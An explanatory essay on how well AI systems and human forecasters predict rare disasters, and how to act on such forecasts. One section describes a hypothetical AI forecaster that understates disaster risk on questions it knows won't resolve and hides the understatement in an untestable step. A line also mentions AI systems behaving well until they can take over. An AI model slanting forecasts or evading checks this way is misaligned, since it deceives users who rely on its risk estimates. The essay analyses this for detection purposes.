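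The next table shows the correlation between models' rankings on capability and on accuracy. A positive number means that more capable models forecast better, and a negative number means that they forecast worse.

| Series | Correlation |
|---|---|
| FreeCiv games, nearest date | +0.67 |
| FreeCiv games, furthest date | −0.42 |
| Simulated epidemics | −0.62 |
| Linear growth followed by a drop | +0.61 |
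| COVID-19 cases in 60 countries | −0.54 |
| House prices in 19 US cities from the end of 2005 | −0.67 |
| Prices in 12 periods of hyperinflation | −0.59 |
| US measles cases, 2 weeks ahead | +0.64 |
| US measles cases, 20 weeks ahead | −0.41 |

Comparing the simulated epidemics with the linear series helps isolate the cause. In each epidemic, the models were given 60 days of unlabeled numbers and forecast up to 210 days ahead. Cases grew exponentially until a public health measure slowed the spread. More capable models detected the exponential growth and extended it further, so they missed by more when it stopped. In the linear series, where growth was linear before the drop, extending the trend caused smaller errors and more capable models did better.

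The COVID-19, housing and hyperinflation data can't show how often a trend breaks, because Merrill and colleagues chose them knowing that the trend had broken. The measles data are better evidence because they cover 1,339 seasons in individual states from 1928 to 1962, which the researchers didn't select by how the outbreak ended.

Telling the models what the numbers represented helped in some cases. For COVID-19, naming the country and the starting date changed the correlation from −0.49 to +0.39. For hyperinflation it made no difference, although models identified the crisis in 46 of 48 cases when asked directly about these episodes. In one forecast for Brazil in the 1980s, Claude Opus 4.6 noted that a currency reform might stabilize prices but still followed the trend, and its median forecast was about seven million times too high.

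Errors like this can't be detected with a single yes-or-no question. Two models may give nearly the same chance of more than 1,000 cases even if one puts the 90th percentile at 5,000 cases and the other at five million. When Merrill and colleagues turned the FreeCiv ranges into yes-or-no forecasts of whether the outcome would be above the median, the correlation with capability was +0.50. For the full ranges of the same quantities, it was −0.51.

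### Do the two papers contradict each other?

In November, Lee and colleagues found that more capable models gave better ranges in all three of their simulators, including FreeCiv and a disease simulator. They also found that the models' upper estimates were too low. Outcomes should exceed a calibrated 75th percentile at most 25% of the time. They exceeded the models' 75th percentile estimates 56% of the time for FreeCiv quantities 150 turns ahead, and 82% of the time for measles 20 weeks ahead.

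The May paper's results agree on the upper estimates. Measles cases 16 weeks ahead stayed below the models' 90th percentile only 21% of the time, when they should have done so 90% of the time. More capable models set this estimate higher, which brought the frequency closer to 90% but made their average score worse.

A model whose estimates are often too low can still score better than one whose estimates never are. When a 90th percentile estimate is scored, each case by which it is too low adds 0.9 to the penalty, and each case by which it is too high adds 0.1. Suppose eight measles seasons have 1,000 cases each and two have 100 each. One model estimates 500 every season. It is too low in eight of the ten seasons, and its total penalty is 3,680. Another model estimates 1,200 in nine seasons and 100,000 in one of the mild ones. It is never too low, but its total penalty is 10,260, almost all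 of it from the estimate of 100,000.

Merrill and colleagues attribute the extra penalties to ordinary seasons with few cases, which they describe as more common. This doesn't fit their figure of 21% for measles, which means that on average at most about a fifth of the upper estimates were too high. A few enormous overestimates are a more likely cause. Several models had average errors of over 100,000 cases on this measure, while the best had errors of around 400.

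The papers still disagree about whether ability helps on FreeCiv, and several differences in design could explain this:

- **Quantities.** The May paper includes each civilization's treasury, which lost over 40% of its peak value in 91% of the games. The November paper has no range questions about the treasury. Without it, the correlation in May for the quantities most likely to decline was only −0.26 at the furthest date, which could be chance.
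- **Outcomes.** The May paper used 55 games with one outcome each, as did the benchmark's first version, which *ForecastBench-Sim* (2026) described in June. The November paper used eight games with 1,000 continuations each, so it has less luck in the outcomes but fewer starting positions.
- **Models.** The November paper tested newer models and left out the weakest ones from May.

The papers don't test both sets of FreeCiv questions on the same models, so it isn't clear which difference matters most.

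The disease forecasts differ mainly in the information the models had. In November, the report gave the region's population of 5,000, the infection rate and a description of how the disease spread. Growth had to stop when no one was left to infect, and a model could estimate when that would happen. A basic set of epidemic equations, using only numbers from the report, beat 17 of the 24 models. In May, the models had only a rising series of numbers from a population of up to a million, and the measure that ended the growth came after the last of these numbers. Nothing in the data showed when the growth would stop or how high it could go, so a model that extended the curve could miss by far more than in November.

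## Does skill on ordinary questions carry over to rare, high-stakes ones?

Nobody can score a forecast of a rare disaster in time to use it, so people judge the forecaster instead. They reason as follows:

1. This forecaster is accurate on questions that resolve.
2. A question about a rare disaster draws on the same skills.
3. So the forecaster's answer to it deserves similar trust.

The best human forecasters and AI systems have good records on ordinary questions, so whether they will do well on rare, high-stakes ones depends mostly on whether those require the same skills. Some skills clearly apply to both. Estimating the chance of a pandemic, like forecasting an election, requires finding base rates, reading the question closely and weighing conflicting evidence. But forecasters also pick up habits from feedback, and on ordinary questions they often do well by expecting little to change.

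*Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI*, an essay by a member of the forecasting group Samotsvety, gives the example of a world with a 2% chance of a catastrophe each year. Until one happens, a forecaster who always says 0% has a slightly better Brier score than one who correctly says 2%. There is an 82% chance of no catastrophe in ten years, so someone who picks the forecaster with the better ten-year record will usually pick the one who ignores the risk.

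Forecasts about disasters also tend to be longer-range. The essay quotes psychologist Philip Tetlock, whose research led to the Good Judgment Project, on his finding that experts' accuracy fell toward chance about five years out. A later study of slow-changing political matters found a low Brier score of 0.07 for forecasts 25 years ahead, but if only 8% of the events in such a study happened, someone who said 8% every time would score about the same.

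### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute had 169 superforecasters and subject experts answer 172 questions about threats to humanity, some resolving within a few years and others as late as 2100. By mid-2025, 38 had resolved. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* lists the probabilities participants had given to results that AI systems later achieved.

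| What AI achieved | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (exams in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions on long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Participants made the opposite mistake about climate technology, expecting faster progress than occurred. The median superforecaster predicted that machines would remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the median expert predicted 0.60 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. A general rule to expect faster change would therefore have improved the AI forecasts but made these worse.

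Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. Individual participants didn't beat a formula that predicted no change, partly because many questions asked about unlikely events that didn't happen. Such a formula is useless for judging how likely a disaster is, but it scores well on a short record in which no disaster occurs.

The institute also checked whether the more accurate participants held different views on long-run risks. The correlations were all close to zero, so listening only to the most accurate people would not have favored either those who were worried about these risks or those who weren't. With 169 people, a correlation of more than about 0.15 would normally have been statistically significant, but 38 questions measure skill poorly. If luck accounts for three quarters of the variation in measured accuracy, a true correlation of 0.3 between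 skill and risk views would show up as only 0.15. The results therefore don't rule out a modest link, and they don't show whose long-run forecasts are right.

### The Millennium Prize forecasts

Forecasts of AI progress provide another test, because some events that most forecasters thought unlikely or distant have already happened. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for solving each of seven famous problems, and by 2025 mathematicians had solved only one. On September 8, 2026, OpenAI announced that its AI had solved another. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) explains that the proof shows the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can sometimes "blow up".

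Forecasters had expected a longer wait. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, cites a survey that asked over 1,000 AI researchers when AI would solve a problem of this kind. *Wave 2* (2025) reports how the Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) answered a similar question. The table also includes the crowd forecast from Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024) and a forecast that Alexander attributes to top human and AI forecasters.

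| Forecasters | Date of forecast | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers | December 2024 | Median date around 2054 |
| 277 LEAP experts | August–September 2025 | 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030, 60% by 2040 |
| 17 Metaculus users | June 2026 | 26.5% before 2030, median December 2035 |
| Top human and AI forecasters | Summer 2026 | 5% by the end of 2026 |

A quarter of the LEAP experts gave at least a 50% chance by 2030, and another quarter gave 10% or less. The 58 superforecasters on the panel had almost the same median for 2030 as the experts.

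The panel's forecasts depend on the Clay Institute's timing as well as AI ability, because a problem counts as solved only when the institute says so. The Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* explains that this takes at least two years after publication, so a proof had to appear by the end of 2025 to count by the end of 2027. Dan Mayland, the superforecaster in the interview, therefore gave 2% for 2027 but 40% for 2030. The Navier-Stokes proof can't count before September 2028, so the panel's 10% for 2027 will probably get a good Brier score, even though AI had solved the problem more than a year before the deadline.

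The Metaculus question instead requires the AI to work independently. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI says it cracked one of math’s grand challenges*, describes a dispute over credit between OpenAI and two mathematicians who had used AI models to develop a very similar approach to part of the problem. OpenAI denied that its researchers or AI agents had seen the pair's work before its release. Small differences in wording, such as the independence requirement, can decide how a question resolves, so a forecaster's score partly reflects skill at reading rules.

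### What a run of surprises shows

The 5% forecast for 2026 may have been reasonable. Someone who correctly gives a 5% chance to each of 20 unrelated events has a 64% chance of seeing at least one happen. People also remember this forecast because the event happened. OpenAI's own researchers were surprised too. Noam Brown said "We didn't expect it to solve any" of the six remaining problems when they set their model to work on them, according to The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026).

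Several surprises in the same direction are stronger evidence than one, but how much stronger depends on whether they share a cause. If the four AI outcomes in the 2022 tournament were independent, the superforecasters' probabilities would imply about a 0.003% chance of all four happening. But faster AI progress makes all of them more likely. If they were as closely linked as possible, the chance would be 2.3%, the probability of the least likely outcome, the Olympiad result. The four surprises together could therefore be little stronger evidence than the Olympiad result alone.

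Later surveys add to the evidence because forecasters had time to learn from earlier mistakes, yet their forecasts were often too low again. If people fully correct their views after each error, nobody can predict the direction of the next one. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the median expert expected AI to score 75% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by 2030. The top score was 94% by September 2026, according to Todd. Superforecasters also expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined annualized revenue of $90 billion at the end of 2026, and the two companies passed $100 billion in July.

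However, counting errors early exaggerates this pattern, because a forecast for 2030 can be shown to be too low as early as 2026 but can't be shown to be too high until 2030. The fairest test uses questions that all resolve on a fixed date.

Epoch AI analyzed a survey in which 421 people forecast AI progress up to the end of 2025. The median forecasts for benchmarks were mostly close to the actual results.

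| Benchmark | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 62% | 82% |

The same people did worse at forecasting AI's effects outside the laboratory. They expected three leading AI companies to have annualized revenue of $16 billion, but it was $30.4 billion. They gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of the risk from biological and similar weapons to "high", which it did. But they overestimated how many Americans would name technology as the country's most important problem.

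These participants were unusual, since most had worked on or studied AI and half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. They also forecast only one year ahead. Their FrontierMath forecast was almost exact, while the LEAP experts' five-year forecast for the same benchmark was more than three years too slow. The longer horizon may explain only part of the difference in accuracy, since the two groups also differed.

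Some forecasts have predicted faster AI progress than actually occurred. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, describes AI automating its own development within two years. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace. They later raised that estimate to about 75%.

Skill in one part of a subject doesn't always extend to another. *Forecasting alpha is running out* (Nardo, 2026) looks back at Daniel Kokotajlo's earlier scenario, *What 2026 Looks Like*. The scenario's technical predictions mostly held up, but its political and cultural ones mostly didn't. This is only one case, but it is relevant to forecasting disasters, because whether a dangerous technology does harm also depends on how governments and companies react.

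These records suggest that forecasters can be accurate about the next year of a measurable trend and still miss what happens when a trend continues longer or speeds up. They don't show that all forecasts of rare events are too low, since the climate forecasts were too optimistic and most of the unlikely events in the 2022 tournament didn't happen.

### Splitting a disaster into steps

If skill doesn't automatically carry over, a forecaster can try to connect the rare event to questions that people can check. Engineers do this by estimating the chance of each step toward an accident. Suppose a reactor's pump has a 1% chance of failing in a year. If it fails, the backup has a 5% chance of failing too, and if both fail, the operators have a 10% chance of missing the problem. The chance of all three happening in a year is 0.005%.

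The calculation assumes that the list includes every route to the accident and that each probability is conditional on the earlier steps. If a power cut causes half of the pump failures and also disables the backup, the backup's chance of failing once the pump has failed is over 50%, and the total risk is about ten times as high. A record on separate pumps and backups wouldn't show this.

Lorenz and Fritz (2026), in *Scalable Delphi*, tested whether language models can estimate such steps. They asked panels of five simulated experts to predict how often an AI system would succeed at cybersecurity tasks, given other systems' results. With two leading models, the average error was 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points, compared with 12 to 20 points for guessing the average of the other results. When Lorenz and Fritz hid the names of the systems and the benchmark, the estimates became almost useless,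 so the panels were relying on relevant information and not just on patterns in the numbers.

This supports using AI for moderately likely steps. The support is weaker for unlikely ones, since a five-point error is minor for a 50% step but could turn 1% into 6%. The panelists were also overconfident. Their stated ranges included the right answer only 39% to 80% of the time, depending on the benchmark. Their estimates agreed with human experts' on most quantities and differed most on long-range forecasts. Nobody could check the combined risk from such steps.

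### Early warnings and consistency checks

Another approach is to look for early signs that a disaster is coming. In a separate project, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI. One group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the other at 0.12%. The two groups worked together to find questions resolving by 2030 whose answers would most change their minds.

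Suppose the two groups agree on a warning sign that has a 50% chance of appearing by 2030 if a catastrophe is coming and a 5% chance if it isn't. By Bayes' rule, seeing the sign would raise the skeptics' estimate from 0.12% to 1.2% and the other group's from 20% to 71%. If the sign didn't appear, the estimates would fall to about 0.06% and 12%. Either way, the groups would still be far apart. A sign would have to be about 200 times as likely before a catastrophe as otherwise to move the skeptics to 20%.

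The method also assumes that warning signs will appear before the danger does and that both sides agree beforehand on what those signs would mean. *Hurdles* points out that some people expect AI systems to behave well until they can take over, so these people make few distinctive short-term predictions. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) also cites the lack of good short-term proxies for long-run outcomes as a reason ordinary tournaments suit this subject poorly. So far, the resolved questions from the 2022 tournament have not favored either side.

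We can also check a forecaster's probabilities against each other without waiting for any outcome. A catastrophe by 2050 can't be less likely than one by 2040. A yearly chance of 0.1% is inconsistent with a 10% chance over 25 years, since it adds up to only about 2.5%. *ForecastBench-Sim* cites work by Daniel Paleka and colleagues that tests language models this way.

Consistency checks are good for finding careless forecasters, because contradictory answers can't all be right, but the checks can't show that a careful forecaster has the right level of risk. If the true risk is 1% a year, a forecaster who says 0.1% a year and 2.5% over 25 years still passes, because the two answers are consistent even though both are too low.

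### Extrapolating from smaller events

Small accidents are more common than large ones, so their frequency might help estimate the risk of a disaster. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports mid-2026 LEAP forecasts of the chance that an AI-driven event kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage by 2050. The median expert put the chance at 62% and the median superforecaster at 70%.

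To get from there to a larger disaster, we need to know how quickly events become rarer as they grow. A 62% chance corresponds to about one expected event. For simplicity, we can treat the forecast as referring only to deaths. If events ten times as deadly are three times as rare, the chance of one that kills 500,000 people is about 1.2%. If they are ten times as rare, it is about 0.01%. Both assumptions fit the forecast for the smaller event, but the results differ more than a hundredfold.

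We have long records of earthquakes from which to estimate this relationship, but not of AI accidents. The method also assumes that large disasters have the same causes as small ones, and a deliberate takeover by an AI system may have different causes from an accident. In Lorenz and Fritz's tests, the panels made their largest errors on one benchmark when the hidden system had outperformed every system they had seen. This suggests that AI forecasters also have trouble beyond the range of their examples.

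### Conditional questions and simulated worlds

People who make decisions about disasters usually want to know how the risk depends on what they do. A *conditional* forecast gives the probability of one event if another happens. That can be very different from a *causal* forecast, which is an estimate of how much an action would change the probability.

Suppose one year in five is risky for banks. A regulator tightens its rules in 80% of risky years and 10% of calm ones. Without tighter rules, the chance of a major bank failure is 10% in a risky year and 1% in a calm one, and tightening halves both. Failures then happen in 3.5% of the years with tighter rules and 1.5% of the years without them. A correct conditional forecast would make the rules look harmful even though they halve the risk.

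Alexander reports that about a year before his November 2026 article, the Forecasting Research Institute found AI systems significantly worse at conditional questions than at ordinary ones. The specialists he spoke to thought AI had improved but was still behind top superforecasters. Several companies already sell conditional forecasts. An AI system could also approximate a causal forecast by working through many combinations of conditions, such as risky or calm years in the bank example, which would be too much work for people. This helps only if the combinations include the conditions that matter.

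Researchers can check such forecasts in simulated worlds. Besides the rare-event tests, *ForecastBench-Sim* asked its models to forecast events in FreeCiv games, told them one fact about what happened later, and asked again. When the fact should have moved the probability by more than five points, the models changed their forecasts in the right direction 86% to 94% of the time. But the changes were often too large or too small, so the new forecasts were on average no better than the old ones. None of the models beat a base rate that ignored the new fact.

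The models did better on a causal question about a simulated epidemic. They forecast new infections if 25%, 50% or 90% of people were vaccinated, and the researchers reran the simulation with and without vaccination to find the true effect. All 23 models with complete answers beat a baseline that ignored the vaccine, and more capable models were usually more accurate. The report described how the disease spread and how well the vaccine worked, information that is often missing in a real emergency.

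Using such tests to judge real forecasts assumes that the same models do well in both settings. Model rankings in the simulated worlds correlated at 0.90 with Metaculus's ranking but only 0.37 with ForecastBench's. The link with Metaculus was no longer clear after the researchers adjusted for general ability, which may therefore explain most of the agreement. They also suggest training models in simulated worlds, but nobody has yet tested whether this improves forecasts of real events.

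### A forecaster with a stake in the answer

All these methods assume the forecaster is trying to give the right answer. A company may have reasons to play down the risks of its own product, and an AI system might play down the risks of giving AI systems more control. Even a forecaster paid for accuracy has a distorted incentive on questions about human extinction, because nobody could collect the reward for predicting it correctly.

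Forecasters with a stake in the outcome can still be right. In January 2025, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said that his company and a team of mathematicians were close to solving a Millennium Prize Problem, perhaps within a year and a half. LEAP panelists with low forecasts mostly ignored this or dismissed it as corporate talk. The Navier-Stokes proof came 20 months later, although from a rival company. Todd finds that AI company leaders were often slightly too optimistic about timing but closer than most other forecasters, which anyone can check because the questions have resolved.

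A forecaster that is accurate on checkable questions may still slant its answers to others. Suppose two forecasters give identical, perfectly calibrated answers to every question that will resolve. Both believe a certain disaster has a 2% chance, but one reports 0.1%. Their records are the same, so a user can't tell from them which forecaster is honest. If the user starts with a 10% probability that a forecaster slants its answers, and slanted forecasters are as good at ordinary questions as honest ones, that probability should still be 10% after a million accurate forecasts.

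This problem arises only if the forecaster can tell which questions will resolve. A tester can make that harder by mixing real questions with simulated ones, but a question about human extinction is easy to recognize. Splitting the disaster into steps can help more. If five steps each have a 46% chance given the earlier ones, the total is about 2%, so a forecaster who reports 0.1% while estimating the steps honestly contradicts itself. It could avoid this by reporting 25% for each step. If similar steps occur elsewhere and their outcomes become known, about 30 resolved questions of one kind are enough to tell 25% from 46% reliably. But the forecaster could instead put all of the understatement into a step that has never happened, and a tester couldn't detect that from past outcomes.

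## What if a single wrong forecast does irreversible harm?

Someone may have to act on a forecast of a disaster without being able to check it. Regret bounds are little help here, because they let good rounds offset bad ones. The Brier score caps the penalty for a wrong forecast, but the harm from acting on that forecast has no such cap. If the harm is permanent, there may be no later rounds to offset it.

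### An error that ends the game

Suppose a machine has two levers, and its operator pulls one each day for 1,000 days. One lever earns 1 every time. The other permanently wrecks the machine, which then earns nothing. The levers look the same, so the first pull is a guess. The operator has a 50% chance of losing all 1,000, so the expected loss is 500, or 0.5 per day, and a longer run doesn't lower that average. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) uses a similar example to show that no algorithm can guarantee good results without information about which action is the trap.

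Standard regret leaves out almost all of this loss, because it compares the operator's choice each day with the other choice on the same day, after the same history. Once the machine is wrecked, both levers earn nothing, so the operator has no regret from the second day on. The total regret is 1, or 0.001 per day, although the operator has lost 1,000. *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary* (Arora, Dekel and Tewari, 2012) proposes *policy regret*, which compares the learner with someone who had played the best single action from the start. Here the policy regret is 1,000. The paper proves that no algorithm can keep policy regret low if early actions can affect losses forever.

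Learning becomes possible again if the effects of an action wear off after a fixed number of rounds. Arora and colleagues have the learner repeat each action for a batch of rounds, so that earlier actions no longer matter for most of the batch. This turns a regret bound of order $\sqrt{T}$ into a policy regret bound of order $T^{2/3}$. If the constants are 1, reaching an average regret of 0.1 takes 1,000 rounds instead of 100.

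Permanent effects are especially dangerous for an algorithm that must eventually do well in every possible environment, because it has to keep trying everything in case an untried action is better. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) proves that such an agent is certain to end up either destroyed or unable to reach any situation that could destroy it. The theorem assumes only that no course of action earns nearly perfect rewards forever. An agent stuck in a trap counts as optimal by the usual definition, since nothing it could do would be better. Cohen and colleagues propose an agent that leaves the exploring to a mentor.

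### Multiplying the chances of survival

In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) work out how much a mentor can help. In each round, the learner sees a situation and either chooses an action or asks the mentor, who shows what they would do. Every action has some chance of avoiding catastrophe in that round, given that none has happened yet. Multiplying the chances for the actions taken gives the probability of avoiding catastrophe in all the rounds, and regret is the mentor's probability minus the learner's.

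The product of the per-round survival chances can be tiny even when the average risk per round is small. A learner with a 99.9% chance of surviving each round has only a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 rounds. Suppose the learner's total added risk grows like $\sqrt{T}$, as many regret bounds allow. After a million rounds, the average added risk is only 0.1% per round, but the chance of surviving them all is about $e^{-1000}$. The *total* added risk therefore has to shrink toward zero as the number of rounds grows.

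The learner never observes these chances, only that no catastrophe has happened so far. To learn anything from the mentor's answers, it needs an assumption Plaut and colleagues call local generalization: an action the mentor takes in one situation is almost as safe in a similar one, with added risk at most proportional to the distance between the two situations.

Even with this assumption, a learner that asks the mentor in a shrinking share of rounds is almost certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case. The proof uses many tiny risks. Suppose each situation is a random number between 0 and 1, and an opponent divides the range into 10,000 equal sections. In each section, one of two actions is safe, and the other has a risk that rises from zero at the edges to 1 in 20,000 in the middle. The opponent randomly chooses which action is safe in each section, so the mentor's answer about one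 section gives no information about the others.

A learner that asks its mentor for advice 1,000 times in a million rounds gets none in at least 9,000 sections. It guesses wrong in about half of those sections, so it faces an average risk of 1 in 40,000 per round for about 450,000 rounds. Its chance of survival is about 0.001%, although the mentor's own choices carry no risk.

The learner can do much better if the mentor's rule comes from a known family that would be simple enough to learn if mistakes were harmless. One example is "operate if the tumor is larger than a certain size," provided that the opponent can't concentrate the cases too closely around the cutoff. The algorithm runs a version of exponential weights on the possible rules, and it updates the weights by asking the mentor for help at random times. It also asks when it is about to take an action that the mentor hasn't shown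 it in a similar enough situation. The weights keep mistakes rare, while asking about unfamiliar situations keeps the risk from each mistake small.

If $n$ numbers describe each situation, the learner's added chance of catastrophe over all $T$ rounds is of order $T^{-1/(2n+1)}$, up to logarithms. The share of rounds in which the learner asks for help is of order $T^{-1/(4n+2)}$, the square root of the first rate. The table sets constants to 1 and ignores logarithms.

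| Numbers describing a situation | Rounds for 10% added risk | Rounds for 1% added risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1 million |
| 2 | 100,000 | 10 billion |
| 5 | 10¹¹ | 10²² |
| Share of rounds with a question | 32% | 10% |

### Actions with lasting consequences

This model compares the learner's actions with the mentor's in the same situations. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) lets each action influence which situations come next. The learner and the mentor start in the same place, but each then faces the situations its own actions lead to, so wrecking the machine on the first day counts against the learner on every later day. The learner also has to earn rewards, not just survive.

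Under similar conditions, average regret and the share of rounds in which the algorithm asks a question both fall at the rate $T^{-1/(2n+2)}$, where $n$ is how many numbers describe each situation. Roughly, the proof treats straying from the mentor's path as the catastrophe. Straying can lose at most the rewards of all $T$ rounds, so if the total chance of straying shrinks to zero, the average loss does too. If the constants are 1, reaching an average regret of 0.1 takes 10,000 rounds when $n = 1$ and $10^{12}$ when $n = 5$. Plaut and colleagues write that the algorithm isn't ready for practical use, partly because it needs a perfect measure of how unfamiliar a situation is.

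Both models measure regret against the mentor's performance, so a learner that copies a reckless mentor has no regret. Kosoy shows that the learner can outperform its adviser if the adviser never enters a trap and has at least a small chance of choosing the best action each time. But this result assumes that the real environment is on a finite list of possible environments.

### Who could advise on an event nobody has seen?

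A surgeon who supervises a surgical robot has seen operations go wrong, but nobody has experience with a disaster that has never happened. A prospective mentor's clean record is also weak evidence, because it can't rule out a small risk. Engineers who have studied near misses and people who have watched simulated disasters may give useful advice, but they have to extrapolate from cases that may not be similar enough. Plaut and colleagues suggest that avoiding an application altogether may be better if no mentor is almost always safe.

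*Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) studies a learner that has no mentor but can abstain. Abstaining earns 0, while acting earns at most 1 and can lose any amount. The paper's algorithm acts only in situations fairly close to one known to be safe, and stops acting in any region where the results are clearly bad. If 10% of 1,000 situations are too unfamiliar for it to act, it can miss up to 100 in total reward.

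If every situation is far from the familiar one, no algorithm can guarantee that its average regret will shrink. A single attempt could be catastrophic, but a learner that always abstains may miss a gain in every round, and it never learns what would have happened if it had acted. A forecaster facing an unprecedented risk may be in this position.

### When to pay for a precaution

Suppose a precaution costs 1 and prevents a disaster that would cost 1,000. Without it, the expected loss is 1,000 times the probability of the disaster, so the precaution is worth buying if that probability is above 0.1%. This is the standard cost-loss rule from weather forecasting, which Roulston and Smith (2004) discuss in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*.

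Suppose one forecaster puts this year's chance of the disaster at 0.05% and another at 0.3%. The expected loss is 0.5 under the first forecast and 3 under the second, so the user should spend the money only under the second.

No available record can show whether the yearly chance of a disaster is 0.05% or 0.3%. A century without a disaster has a probability of 95% in the first case and 74% in the second. A reliable test would take about 1,400 independent years, and an error this small barely changes the Brier score.

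The choice also depends on whether the 1,000 includes everything the disaster would destroy. If it covers only the immediate damage, and the disaster would also permanently end an activity worth another 4,000, the threshold falls to 0.02% and the precaution is worth taking under either forecast.

### Acting without knowing the risk

If the loss really is 1,000, the user can still look for a choice that works reasonably well under both forecasts. The next table adds a precaution that halves the risk at a loss of 0.1. The figures are expected total losses.

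| Choice | If the chance is 0.05% | If the chance is 0.3% |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0.50 | 3.00 |
| Full precaution | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Cheap precaution | 0.35 | 1.60 |

A user who acts on an upper bound, the highest plausible probability of disaster, buys the full precaution. This costs 0.5 more than doing nothing if the low forecast is right, and saves 2 if the high one is. But short records almost never rule out a risk of 0.1%, so a user who relied only on them would have to take precautions against every disaster anyone could name. With 200 such disasters, each with a true chance of 0.05%, the precautions would cost 200 a year to prevent an average loss of 100.

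Some regulators limit how far the cost of a precaution can exceed its expected benefit. HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, told a 1987 inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station that precautions for workers could cost up to three times their expected benefit. For the public, the factor was 2 for low risks and 10 for high ones. A factor of 3 would lower the threshold in the example to 0.033%, so the user would act on either forecast. HSE has no formula for the factor and judges each case separately.

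**Taking a partial precaution.** The partial precaution beats doing nothing whenever the chance of harm is above 0.02%, so the two forecasters can agree on it without settling their dispute. But it leaves some risk, and if the high forecast is right, its expected loss is 0.6 higher than that of the full precaution.

**Seeking independent forecasts.** If the user considers the two forecasts equally likely to be right, the average chance is 0.175%, and taking the full precaution for 1 is better than doing nothing. Someone who knew which forecast was right would pay 1 if it was the higher one and otherwise do nothing and expect to lose 0.5, for an average of 0.75. Knowing which forecast is right is therefore worth only 0.25 for this decision, though it would be worth 250 across 1,000 similar ones. Another opinion is worth less, especially if it comes from an AI system that makes the same errors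 as the others.

**Delaying irreversible steps.** Suppose a company can release a technology but never recall it. The technology earns 1 a year, and its yearly chance of causing the disaster is either 0.05% or 0.3%. Counting expected losses from the disaster, the company gains an average of 0.5 a year if the low forecast is right and loses an average of 2 a year if the high one is. If harmless trials provide 700 relevant cases a year, the company can tell the two forecasts apart in about two years and forgoes at most 1 in expected net gains by waiting. If it learns from only one case a year, it needs about 1,400 years and could forgo 700.

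Saligrama's *When Can Safe Controllers Adapt?* (2026) proves that waiting can be useless when tests use up the safety margin. In one example, an operator doesn't know whether a machine is healthy or worn. Running a worn machine hard uses up its limited heat tolerance, but running it gently reveals little about its condition. The operator can therefore collect only a fixed amount of evidence before risking the machine, however long they wait. If the permitted chance of failure is one in a million, the evidence has to make "healthy" about a million times as likely as "worn". An operator who can't get that much evidence has to keep running the machine gently, and the lost earnings grow in proportion to time. Waiting works better when a safe test can be repeated. In the paper's braking example, braking as hard as possible is both safe and informative, so the average loss shrinks toward zero.

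### The cost of false alarms

A low threshold produces many false alarms. If the chance of the disaster really is 0.3%, about 997 out of 1,000 warnings will be followed by no disaster. Roulston and Smith apply the cost-loss rule to Aesop's shepherd boy. Responding to an alarm costs six villagers an hour's work each, at $10 an hour, for a total of $60, while a wolf would kill three sheep worth $600 in total. The boy should therefore cry wolf whenever the chance of a wolf is above 10%, even if up to 90% of his alarms are false.

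People may start ignoring warnings after too many false alarms. If they ignore half of the warnings in the precaution example, the expected cost at a 0.3% chance rises from 1 to 2 per warning. Roulston and Smith model this by assuming that people comply more often when the threshold for a warning is higher. In one case with a cost-loss ratio of 1%, raising the threshold from 1% to about 30% cuts the expected cost by more than half. But a higher threshold helps this much only if forecasters often give high probabilities. When such forecasts are rare and people are very intolerant of false alarms, the saving is less than 5%. For a disaster whose forecast probability never rises above 0.3%, a 30% threshold would never trigger a warning.

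Studies of tornado warnings disagree about how much false alarms matter. Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, found that the actual false alarm rate in a county in the southeastern United States didn't predict whether residents took protective action. Residents' estimates of the rate were also unrelated to the actual rate. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* compares areas across the country and finds more deaths and injuries where false alarms are more common. People may respond differently to warnings that are false 99.7% of the time. Permanent precautions, such as a reinforced roof, don't depend on anyone responding to a warning.
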